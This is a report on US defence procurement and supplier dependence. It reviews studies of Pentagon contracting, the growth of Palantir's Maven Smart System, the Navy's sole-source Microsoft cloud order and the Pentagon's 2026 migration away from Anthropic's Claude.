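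Carril and Duggan relied on the fact that a merger changes some markets much more than others. Before Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995, Martin Marietta had about 21 per cent of the weapons market and Lockheed had almost none of it, so the Pentagon lost little choice there. In research and development the two firms had about 9 and 11 per cent, so the merger removed a serious competitor. Simply comparing concentrated markets with others would be misleading, because a firm that is clearly the best may dominate its market, and officials may see no point in holding a competition.

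The study measures concentration by adding up the squares of all the firms' market shares. A merger between two firms with 10 per cent each raises this index by 0.02, because their contribution goes from 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 to 0.2² = 0.04. Carril and Duggan estimate that an increase of this size raises the share of spending awarded without competition, or to a sole bidder, by 6.8 percentage points, from an average of 42 per cent. The margin of error is wide, from about 2 to 12 points. The same increase raises the share of spending under cost-plus contracts, in which the government reimburses a firm's costs and adds a fee, by 5.1 points from an average of 15.1 per cent. They found no such changes in the markets that would have been affected by a merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which the government blocked. This makes it less likely that firms were merging in markets where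 competition was already about to decline.

The researchers found no evidence that the mergers made procurement more expensive. Spending did not rise in the affected markets, and officials modified contracts less often. In a separate sample of 194 major weapons programmes, costs at the merged firms rose 1 to 2 per cent relative to costs elsewhere, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

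This part of the study is weaker. The contract records contain no unit prices, so lower spending could mean that the Pentagon bought less. The study also has no direct measure of quality. The estimate for weapons programmes is imprecise, consistent with anything from a fall of about 9 per cent to a rise of about 13 per cent. Carril and Duggan think the government's power as a buyer best explains the lack of a clear increase. Lockheed Martin, for example, gets about 70 per cent of its revenue from the US government and wants to win future contracts.

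### Why federal IT contracts attract few bids

Kang and Miller (2021), in *Winning by Default*, studied 6,981 federal IT and telecommunications contracts from fiscal 2004 to 2015. The Department of Defense signed two-thirds of them. Officials sought competing bids for only 34 per cent of all the contracts, and the average contract drew 1.6 bids.

In a larger sample that included simpler purchases, officials chose not to hold a competition for 6,183 contracts. They gave patents, copyright or brand as the reason in 64 per cent of cases, follow-on work in 6 per cent and urgency in 5 per cent. The Pentagon's own survey found similar reasons among programmes in sustainment. But these are the reasons officials recorded, and a preference for a brand does not prove that no other product would work. In a 2012 justification for imaging software, officials acknowledged that other vendors sold similar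 products but wrote that only one brand's server technology met their needs.

Kang and Miller then asked how much money additional competition would save. In their model, sellers have either low or high costs, and an official can negotiate with one seller or spend time looking for others. They estimated that 94 per cent of potential sellers had low costs, and that a job costing these sellers about $361,000 would cost a high-cost seller about $41,000 more. An official who approaches only one firm will therefore usually find a low-cost seller, while attracting one more bidder takes effort worth about $1,700.

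Kang and Miller estimate that requiring officials to invite bids for every contract would save $10 per contract. Making officials search hard enough to expect at least two bids would save $950, or less than 0.3 per cent of the price, but the extra effort would cost about $1,400. They conclude that corruption and administrative obstacles explain little of the shortage of bids.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a low-cost seller won every firm-fixed-price contract, in which the price does not depend on the firm's actual costs. The assumption has some support, since such contracts tend to cost less and their prices change less afterwards. But 96 per cent of the contracts were of this type, so the assumption largely accounts for the conclusion that most sellers are low-cost.

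The model also has the official set terms that the seller can only accept or refuse. A ministry facing hold-up is in nearly the opposite position, so the study cannot show how much a locked-in supplier overcharges. It also does not estimate how much the government would save by buying broader rights. Inviting more bids for a product achieves little if only one firm may legally sell it.

### More bidders and worse performance

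Since 2001, US officials have had to advertise on a government website most contracts they expect to exceed $25,000. A job worth $26,000 is much like one worth $24,000, but more firms are likely to hear about the larger one. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* (Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker, 2025) uses this threshold to compare roughly 86,000 contracts worth $10,000 to $40,000 that the Army, Navy and Air Force awarded between fiscal 2015 and 2019.

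Advertising increased the number of bids by about 60 per cent and lowered the price by 6 per cent. It also made a cost overrun 7 per cent more likely and a delay 8 per cent more likely. Overruns and delays increased mainly in services and in more complex purchases, meaning the types of product that usually run over budget.

Most of the deterioration came from different firms winning, rather than from the same firms performing worse. An official who does not advertise can invite firms known to be reliable. Once a contract is advertised, any firm can bid, and for purchases this small officials almost always have to take the lowest acceptable offer. The data contain an unusual number of unadvertised contracts just below $25,000, which suggests that some officials avoid the advertising requirement.

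Carril and colleagues estimate that the Pentagon could save 1.5 per cent, or $104 million a year, by advertising nearly all simple purchases and few complex ones. In their analysis, letting officials decide whether to advertise can work better than a fixed rule for moderately complex purchases, but it also lets officials protect favoured firms. They estimate that officials value low prices and small overruns but also prefer incumbent suppliers. Kang and Miller, by contrast, found that preferences for particular suppliers played only a minor role in IT purchases.

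An Italian study by Coviello and Mariniello, which Carril and colleagues discuss, found that a similar advertising rule lowered prices without causing more delays. Two differences between the Italian and American settings could explain this. The Italian contracts already attracted about 36 bidders on average, compared with 3.5 in the American sample. The Italian auctions also rejected very low bids, which may have kept out firms that promised more than they could deliver.

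The American result is therefore better evidence against choosing complex services on price alone than against competition in general. The study also does not measure whether the Pentagon gets a better price later if a second firm has learned the work, a possible benefit of competition.

### The value of a skilled buyer

*Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) studies US federal contracts for services and construction works. Offices with better staff might have fewer problems simply because their contracts are easier. To separate the effect of competence from that of easier contracts, the study uses the deaths of certain kinds of employees. A death can change an office's competence at a time unrelated to the contracts it is managing.

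"Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes", a study of US federal contracts, used employee deaths to estimate how a procurement office's competence affects its contracts. It found that greater competence reduced delays, cost overruns and the number of renegotiations by economically important amounts, and that cooperation within the office seemed to be an important reason. However, a death also leaves work unfinished and distresses colleagues, so some of the effect could come from disruption rather than lost skill.

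Kang and Miller's data are consistent with this. Agencies where at least 80 per cent of contracting officers had five years' experience were 6 percentage points more likely to seek competing bids. Agencies with heavier workloads received about 0.27 fewer bids per contract. These are only correlations, but Carril and Duggan cite a 2014 study in which Patrick Warren argues that heavier workloads lead officers to award more contracts without competition and on cost-plus terms.

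These findings are encouraging but incomplete for a ministry deciding whether to hire its own engineers. The studies measure the competence and experience of procurement offices, and a contracting officer with twenty years' experience may still be unable to tell whether a targeting model has begun to drift.

### The rush to spend before the year ends

Funds that expire with the fiscal year give US agencies a reason to spend whatever is left. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that federal contract spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, or almost 9 per cent of the annual total.

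Liebman and Mahoney used quality ratings for $130 billion of IT projects to test whether the year-end rush led to worse purchases. The projects that agencies bought at the end of the year had substantially lower ratings. In an earlier version of the paper, Liebman and Mahoney (2013) estimated that these projects were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to score below the central value. Agencies may have prepared good projects too hastily, or they may have funded weak ones because they would otherwise have had to return the money.

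Allowing agencies to keep unspent funds would help with both. One federal agency could already do so for IT, and it had neither a surge in spending nor a drop in quality at the end of the year. This evidence is useful, but it comes from a single agency, which may differ from the others in many ways. Liebman and Mahoney also built a model of agencies' spending, in which letting agencies carry money over improved welfare by up to 13 per cent.

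According to an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Mahoney worked, he and his coauthor set the conditions that Congress not take the saved money for other purposes or cut the next budget by the same amount, since agencies would then have no reason to save. They also acknowledged that Congress would lose some control and that officials might put decisions off.

This is an argument for giving offices longer to spend their funds, which is different from giving one supplier a longer contract. An office with two-year funds could use the extra time to test two platforms against each other. An office with a ten-year enterprise agreement but one-year funds could still face a rush to spend every September, and the agreement would make it easy to spend the money on the existing supplier.

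### Pentagon staff against private firms

The Pentagon has also held competitions in which private firms bid against the Pentagon staff already doing the work. These are called "A-76" competitions, after the government circular that set the rules. The lower price won, but the in-house team had a 10 per cent advantage. In *Reducing Government Spending with Privatization Competitions*, Snyder, Trost and Trunkey (2001) analysed 3,548 competitions that the Pentagon started between 1978 and 1994.

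| Type of work | Started | Completed | Won in-house | Saving on previous cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation services | 968 | 673 | 54% | 30% |
| Intermediate maintenance | 245 | 162 | 41% | 33% |
| Depot maintenance | 29 | 9 | 100% | 15% |
| Data processing | 265 | 95 | 57% | 25% |
| All types, including others | 3,548 | 2,126 | 50% | 31% |

*Percentages rounded. The last two columns cover completed competitions only.*

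The completed competitions saved an estimated $1.46 billion a year in 1996 dollars. The Pentagon had not recorded what the work cost before the competitions, so Snyder and colleagues inferred it from the number of staff. If 40 people had been doing a job and the in-house team offered to do it with 30 for $3 million, the researchers put the old cost at $4 million.

Competitions that the in-house teams won accounted for 24 per cent of the savings, but the teams had also offered to cut costs in many of the competitions they lost. If the Pentagon had kept all the work in-house and held its staff to their bids, it would have achieved 64 per cent of the total savings. This supports the theoretical argument that a provider, in this case the government's own workforce, lowers its price when the buyer has a credible alternative.

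The savings are the difference between bids and earlier costs, so they do not show whether the winners kept to their prices or what happened when the contracts expired, usually after five years. If a firm won and the in-house team dispersed, the Pentagon might have had one fewer credible bidder the next time. The study also does not measure quality, though it cites a base where a cleaning contractor found it cheaper to pay the penalty than to clean the window sills.

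Snyder and colleagues found larger savings in work that is easy to describe in a contract, which fits the theory of Hart and colleagues. Snyder's team estimates that holding a competition for a data-processing function saved about 40 per cent less than holding one for an otherwise similar installation service. The Pentagon also cancelled almost two-thirds of the data-processing competitions, compared with 40 per cent of all competitions. Larger competitions tended to save proportionately more, yet the Pentagon was more likely to cancel them. Commanders may have wanted to protect jobs or keep control of important work.

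Later results favoured public employees more. The Reason Foundation, a think tank that supports privatisation, cites 2007 government figures in *Will Trump, Congress Try to Make the Federal Government Compete Again?* showing that federal staff won 73 per cent of competitions across all agencies. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Renewing OMB Circular A-76 Competitions*, Congress banned the competitions at the Pentagon in the 2008 defence act, after a scandal over conditions at the Walter Reed military hospital, and later extended the ban to the whole government. The ban was still in force at a U.S. House of Representatives (2016) hearing, where a member quoted the former defence secretary Robert Gates as saying in 2010 that reducing the number of contractors had not saved as much as he had hoped. Moving work in either direction may save little if the new provider faces no competition.

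### What the samples leave out

Contracts for AI platforms are much larger and longer than most of those in the recent studies. Carril and colleagues studied contracts worth at most $40,000, with an average planned length of 54 days. Kang and Miller studied contracts that were initially worth less than $1 million and were planned to last no more than 400 days. Both studies excluded umbrella contracts such as the Army's agreement with Palantir.

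None of these studies compares long contracts with short ones for the same product, so they can't show how long a software contract should run. A direct test would need unit prices and renewal prices for similar software under contracts of different lengths. The lengths would also have to differ for reasons unrelated to the software or the buyer.

The finding about competent buyers probably applies to AI, because someone still has to specify the product, check it and deal with changes, and these tasks are harder for a targeting model than for a building. The warning against choosing complex services on price also seems to apply. That is a reason to test bidders' products and check their past work, both of which need skilled staff.

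It would be much riskier to assume from these studies that having few suppliers costs a ministry little. Lockheed Martin depends on the Pentagon for most of its revenue, while an AI company that sells mainly to businesses would have less to lose by raising its price. The officials in Kang and Miller's model can also approach another seller at modest cost, which a ministry already tied to a platform may not be able to do.

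## What deployed AI platforms show about dependence

The Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that American forces use to combine intelligence and choose targets, is the best public example of a military running its operations on one firm's platform for years. Studies of small contracts reveal little about this situation. Because Maven is a single case, it can show how dependence builds up but not how common it is.

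### From drone video to a program of record

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones and satellites recorded far more than its analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites a 2022 estimate by an executive at the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Maven's first software detected, labelled and tracked objects in surveillance footage.

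Google, an early partner in Maven, withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir quickly took over the contract, as Toh and Mullins (2026) recount in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*. A ministry can therefore lose a supplier for reasons unrelated to price. Maven continued without Google, but it was then about a year old and did one fairly narrow job.

The Maven Smart System puts data from many sources on one map and marks possible targets. A user can then compare the aircraft or weapons available, order a strike and watch the result. For several years the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery, produced the models that recognise objects, while the Pentagon's AI office paid for the licences.

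In May 2024 the Army gave Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that the contract was meant to take Maven from a prototype to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American military operations. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion until 2029.

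Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users at that point. It had about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Poland signed a contract for the software in November, according to *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026).

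On 9 March 2026 Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered officials to make the system a programme of record by the end of September, which would give it its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), an analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this as permanent a position as a Pentagon programme can have. The programme's management was less settled, and in August an official said the department was still evaluating "programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026).

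The budget line that pays for Maven was about $103 million in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon requested more than $2 billion, including more than $1.5 billion to widen access to Maven, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). That request exceeds the ceiling the Pentagon had set for all the years to 2029, though Feinberg has since told officials to move Maven's contracts to the Army's enterprise agreement, which has a much higher ceiling. The Pentagon plans to ask for more than $1.9 billion a year from 2028 to 2031. Congress may provide less, and Palantir would not receive all of the money because the budget line also covers cloud computing and other firms' applications.

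Emelia Probasco, a researcher at CSET, told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon needed to signal to the armed services that they should organise training and maintenance for Maven, though it did not strictly need a program of record. Better training would help the forces operate Maven, but it would also make it harder to replace.

### What has built up around Maven

The cost of switching contractors depends on what the armed forces would have to rebuild and whether they own enough of the existing system to give to another firm.

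| Layer | What has built up | Who owns or controls it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data connections | 179 sources at one command in 2024, and more since | The Pentagon owns the data and interfaces | Stated in a Marine Corps message |
| Platform software | Foundry and other tools | Probably Palantir | Conflicting statements |
| Ontology | Definitions of units, targets and threats | Vendors, according to one critic | Alleged of command platforms in general |
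| Security approval | Permission to run on classified networks | A Pentagon official grants it | Documented |
| User habits | More than 100,000 users, and courses to train them | The forces employ the users | Documented |
| Custom workflows | Marine Corps situation reports, for example | Unclear | Use documented, ownership not |
| Engineers | People who connect data, support units and train users | Palantir supplies some of the trainers | Partly documented |

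Official and critical accounts of who owns Maven seem to contradict each other. A Marine Corps message of October 2026 describes it as a government-owned, contractor-operated commercial platform that contains the Pentagon's own data and interfaces (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026). Toh and Mullins write that Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers paid for its development. In a demonstration, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called Maven "Palantir's software-as-a-service product" (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026).

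The most likely explanation is that the Pentagon owns its data and perhaps its installation, while Palantir owns the underlying product. One of the tools listed in the U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* (2025) is Foundry, which Palantir also sells to companies. Toh and Mullins may be right that public money paid for the development, but we would need to see the contracts to know what rights that money bought.

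Even if the Pentagon owns its drone video and radar tracks and can give them to a new supplier, the supplier would still have to connect each source and match it to the right categories. Central Command was using 179 sources in 2024. If each took two weeks, one team would need almost seven years to finish, and seven teams would need about one year. The real time per source is unknown, and some connections would be much easier than others.

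The workflows are harder to count. The U.S. Marine Corps announced that ODIN, an application inside Maven, would be its official tool for situation reports from 7 July 2026. (It is unrelated to the F-35 software of the same name.) If the Marines left Maven, they would have to rebuild that application or find another way to report.

Stanley said in September 2026 that Maven had already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). This spares staff from copying information from one screen to another. But if the forces shut the older systems down, they lose a fallback, which could turn reliance into dependence even if Palantir never raised its price or changed its terms.

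Security approval gives Maven another advantage over a newcomer. Stanley said the full process, from announcing a requirement to getting permission to operate, could take 18 months. NGA had been responsible for Maven's approval, but Feinberg moved that responsibility to the Pentagon's research and engineering directorate. He also let the directorate change the timetable if any step would harm delivery of Maven to the forces. That was sensible during a war, and it suggests the Pentagon would have found any interruption hard to accept.

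Users and engineers also become tied to a platform. Each of the Marines' three main field forces has support representatives to help with Maven, and units can request training teams from NGA or Palantir. The U.S. Army is adding Maven to officer training at its staff college, so part of what officers learn there is how to use one company's product. The budget also pays for engineers to connect new data and turn existing procedures into software, which is likely to give them the kind of inside knowledge that Williamson described.

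### Who decides what counts as a threat

The ontology affects military decisions even if nobody changes supplier. In *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield*, published by War on the Rocks, Kamien (2026) argues that contractors own the definitions inside American command platforms and can change them without notice. Kamien discloses that he runs Mind-Alliance Systems, which sells intelligence and wargaming products to national security clients. His company could gain if the Pentagon took such work away from the large platform firms.

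Suppose a platform marks every rocket launcher within 40 kilometres of friendly troops as a threat. Ten launchers meet this definition, but four have not moved for a week. To reduce clutter on the map, one of the vendor's engineers adds a condition that a launcher must have moved in the past 48 hours. The four launchers disappear from the target list, the commander's morning summary and the program that steers supply convoys away from danger. Their crews may have been hiding until a convoy came within range.

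This change would not break any open standard. The platform would still send other programs an identification number, a position, and "yes" or "no" for threat in the agreed format. Another company's route planner would accept the data and could send a convoy past the four launchers. American law requires modular designs and open interfaces in major weapons programmes, but Kamien points out that these rules govern how components exchange data, not what the categories mean. He expects AI coding tools to make the problem worse, for example by merging two categories to tidy up the code.

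The mechanism is plausible, but Kamien does not document a case of a vendor changing a military definition without telling its customer. His claim that most senior leaders assume a platform's categories follow published doctrine rests on his own experience. A programme office may also have a board that reviews software changes. Kamien replies that such boards usually cover one platform, so three programmes can still define "readiness" in three ways.

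Government ownership would not settle what the definitions should be. In the 2010s, the Joint Doctrine Ontology project translated official military terms into a form that computers could use. This was difficult because software needs exact rules and doctrine leaves room for judgement. Someone still has to choose the 40 kilometres, and at present that may be a vendor's engineer with little military experience.

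In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress gave the Pentagon's chief data officer the job of setting baseline standards for ontologies. When Kamien wrote in March, those standards did not yet apply to the command platforms. A ministry that doesn't own its ontology could still partly protect itself with a contract requiring the vendor to announce every change to a definition, keep a record of it and reverse it on request.

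### The Navy cloud tied to Microsoft

The clearest public figures on the cost of leaving a provider come from cloud computing, which AI platforms run on. In September 2025, Washington Technology reported that Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which buys and maintains the Navy's ships, had chosen Microsoft for a three-year cloud order without competition (*Navy awards Microsoft sole-source cloud contract, admits vendor lock-in risk*). Fifteen Navy organisations use the cloud environment for work including weapons testing, engineering models and tracking which ships are ready to deploy.

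NAVSEA had to explain in writing why it skipped competition. It wrote in its *Justification & Approval for Federal Acquisition Regulation Subpart 16.5 Acquisitions* that hosting the environment on another provider's cloud would mean rebuilding it "from the ground up". Rebuilding would take at least 36 months, during which the Navy would have to pay for both versions. The cost is redacted in the public copy, but GAO's *G2 Ops, Inc* (2026), a decision on a challenge to the award, gives an estimate of $80 million, compared with about $64.6 million for Microsoft's order.

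On these figures, the Navy would have spent less over three years by staying with Microsoft, even if a rival had offered its service for free. The Navy would also have needed Microsoft throughout those three years while it rebuilt the environment. Leaving could save money only over a longer period.

NAVSEA had a reason to stress these obstacles, because it was arguing for an exception to the normal rules. Amazon, Google and Oracle confirmed to NAVSEA that they could not support everything in its current configuration or in the time available, which is not surprising because that configuration consisted of Microsoft services. The figures also do not show that Microsoft overcharged. NAVSEA planned to compare the price with its own estimate and with the catalogue of an existing Pentagon cloud contract, which should have limited what Microsoft could charge.

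The Navy's dependence on Microsoft came from ordinary technical choices. It used Microsoft's own services for databases, encryption keys and monitoring, and to run containers, which package an application with the other software it needs. Containers can make software easier to move, but the Navy had tied its containers to Microsoft's tools. Its security approvals covered that particular arrangement, so changing providers would have required new approvals. Other providers had tools for moving data between networks of different classification, but only Microsoft's had proved able to handle the Navy's types and volumes of data.

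The Navy told GAO that the government had developed the architecture of the new environment, called Bluewater, and owned it, but the justification still required Microsoft's services. A ministry can therefore own a design and still depend on the only firm whose components fit it.

G2 Ops, the small company that ran the old environment, also depended on Microsoft. It told GAO that Microsoft had refused to renew its licence to resell the cloud service. Microsoft and the Pentagon then argued that G2 Ops could not challenge the award because it no longer had a licence. GAO rejected that argument but denied the challenge, finding that the new order did not require technology G2 Ops had developed. G2 Ops sued in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft's Cloud Award Violates Research Program, Suit Says* (2026).

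The Department of the Navy orders cloud services from four providers, so it does not depend on Microsoft alone, and NAVSEA itself also has a $76 million sole-source order with Amazon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon, Microsoft Cloud Services Orders Withstand G2's Protests* (2026). But having two suppliers gives NAVSEA little bargaining power if it cannot move work from one to the other. It plans to use more open container standards, which should make moving easier.

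In January 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general began an audit of sole-source cloud awards (DoD Office of Inspector General, *Project Announcement*, 2026). An audit of many awards could give a much better idea of how common such ties are than the NAVSEA case does.

### What the forces get from Maven

American forces have good reasons to use Maven despite these risks. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led the project, recalled that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. CSIS also quotes an assessment which found that, in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000.

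In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before the system existed. Stanley later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days.

These figures measure speed and staffing, not how many targets the forces identified correctly or how well another platform would have done. It is also easier to match a wartime unit in an exercise than in a war. Even so, a much smaller saving than the one in the exercises could justify a high licence fee.

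Maven's popularity is also evidence in its favour. Probasco said that it was growing because people liked it, and that it might have grown more slowly under the added structure of a program of record. User numbers will become a weaker sign of quality as more units are required to use the system. The Pentagon may also struggle to measure Maven's contribution. CSIS notes that in April 2025 GAO found the department had not set concrete goals for its wider plan to connect sensors, weapons and commanders, of which Maven is now a central part.

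Stanley argues for renting software because the supplier handles development and the Pentagon can keep asking for improvements while the licence lasts. The results so far support him, at least on features. CSIS reports that functions still in development in 2024 are now in widespread use across the armed services. The Pentagon would have needed a large software team of its own to do the same work.

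Palantir presents Maven as open to other companies. Palantir executive Shannon Clark told reporters in 2024 that the firm intended to integrate any data system or AI tool that the government bought and wanted in Maven, as Albon reported. In March 2026 Palantir published examples in which another company's software found objects and sent the results to Maven. The Pentagon's 2027 budget would fund other firms to build applications on the platform. This would give users more applications to choose from, but it would not give them more choice of platform.

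Palantir's statements about openness cover what can be added to Maven, not what the Pentagon could extract if it left. The Marine Corps' statement about ownership is reassuring about the data and interfaces but does not cover the ontology or workflows. When DefenseScoop asked Palantir about Maven, the company referred the questions to the Pentagon, which declined to comment.

Palantir says its software can work with many AI models, and its commercial customers can choose from a catalogue. Maven's users had less choice because few models were available on classified networks. Anthropic's Claude had powered Maven's language-model functions from the start. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily turn on other models. Maven may have been ready to run a second model, but the Pentagon did not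 have one in place when it broke with Anthropic in early 2026.

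## What a forced change of AI supplier showed in 2026

When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, it had to replace an AI supplier during a war and against a deadline, which ministries rarely attempt. NAVSEA's estimate that leaving Microsoft would take 36 months was a forecast by an office that wanted to stay, whereas the removal of Anthropic's model, Claude, was carried out and took about seven months. This is a single American case, and much of the public evidence on its progress comes from Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with the company.

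### How much the Pentagon relied on Claude

Claude is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can summarise reports, answer questions and, when connected to other software, carry out tasks. American intelligence and defence agencies have used it since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic worked with Palantir and Amazon to make Claude the first frontier model (one of the most capable available) on classified government networks, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

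That ceiling is a poor measure of how much the forces relied on Claude, because much of their use went through other firms' products, above all Maven, where Palantir held the contract. If the Pentagon had cancelled only its own agreement with Anthropic, Claude could have stayed in Maven. Language models let the military process five times as many targets a day, according to GZERO Media (2026), but another company's model might have achieved the same speed.

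In February 2026 an unnamed official admitted that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly, because other firms were "just behind" in specialised government uses (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026)). The admission is more credible because it weakened the Pentagon's position in its negotiations with Anthropic.

### The dispute over "all lawful purposes"

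Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that gives staff access to commercial models for unclassified work. The Pentagon insisted on a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

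Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each restriction. He thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough, because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

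The Pentagon objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. A commander under attack could hardly wait for an answer. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a court brief supporting the Pentagon, similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that an essential supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

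Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). If so, the restrictions ruled out little that the Pentagon wanted to do at the time. The dispute was mainly about who would decide on future uses, the authority that Hart and colleagues call residual control.

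On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a firm from military contracts. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with up to six months for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth ordered the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

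### Seven months of migration

| Date in 2026 | Days since the ban | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban |
| 6 March | 7 | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders removal within 180 days |
| 20 March | 21 | A Marine Corps colonel confirms that the service will not use Claude in Maven |
| 8 June | 101 | Tests of OpenAI, Google and xAI models are under way |
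| Late August | About 185 | ChatGPT and Grok are available on GenAI.mil |
| 2 September | 187 | The 180 days run out |
| 10 September | 195 | Michael estimates that 90 per cent of the work has moved |
| Early October | About 220 | The Pentagon states that it has stopped using Claude |

Some civilian agencies acted much faster. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and Treasury staff lost access within about a week. Turning a model off, as these agencies did, is much easier than replacing one that other software depends on.

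McNamee reported for Capital Brief that, according to the Washington Post's sources, the military kept using Claude in Maven for the war with Iran while it waited for a replacement. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton) reports that Colonel Arlon Smith cited the Pentagon's guidance when he ruled out Claude in the Marine Corps' version of Maven. The order therefore took effect at different speeds among users of the same platform.

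By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). OpenAI had announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Under Hegseth's January order, new contracts with all three firms should include the clause Anthropic refused. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, before the Pentagon's own deadline (TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026)).

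Michael's estimate of 90 per cent comes from Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Michael did not explain whether he was counting users, applications or computing work. If the last tenth was the most complicated applications, it could have taken much more than a tenth of the effort. He expected to finish by the end of September. According to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon missed its deadline by more than a month, and nobody explained why.

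It is also unclear when Claude left Maven. Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources said that Claude was still in Maven the week before the Pentagon's October statement. Both accounts could be partly true if Palantir had moved the main functions and left Claude in some less important workflows. But if Maven still relied on Claude for significant work, Michael was wrong about the most important system, and his 90 per cent figure is doubtful too. The seven-month figure for the whole migration is better supported than any date for Maven alone.

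### What the change meant for users and contractors

Replacing the model also meant changing software that other people had built around it. Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters in March that Maven used many prompts and workflows its developers had made with Claude, and that Palantir had to remove them.

Suppose a workflow uses a model to extract a list of vehicles from 30 intelligence reports, with a time and position for each, and another program plots them on a map. If a new model writes the times in local time instead of universal time, the list will look correct but the map will be wrong. An engineer would have to rewrite the instructions, run old reports through the new model and compare the results. Doing this for many workflows could take months, even if the new model is better.

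The Pentagon could judge replacements for Claude without relying on its old supplier, because Pentagon staff and cloud companies already tested each new version of Claude without Anthropic's supervision. They ran security tests, gave the model prompts that imitated real tasks, and compared its answers with baselines and human responses. These tests might still have missed problems specific to a replacement model.

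Scientific American points out that each model makes different kinds of errors. Analysts who had learned which of Claude's answers to double-check would have had to learn again with ChatGPT. After a switch, more errors can reach a commander for a while, even if the new model makes fewer overall, because analysts are still looking for the old model's errors. The same article quotes an expert who called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating" and said even installing Microsoft Office took months.

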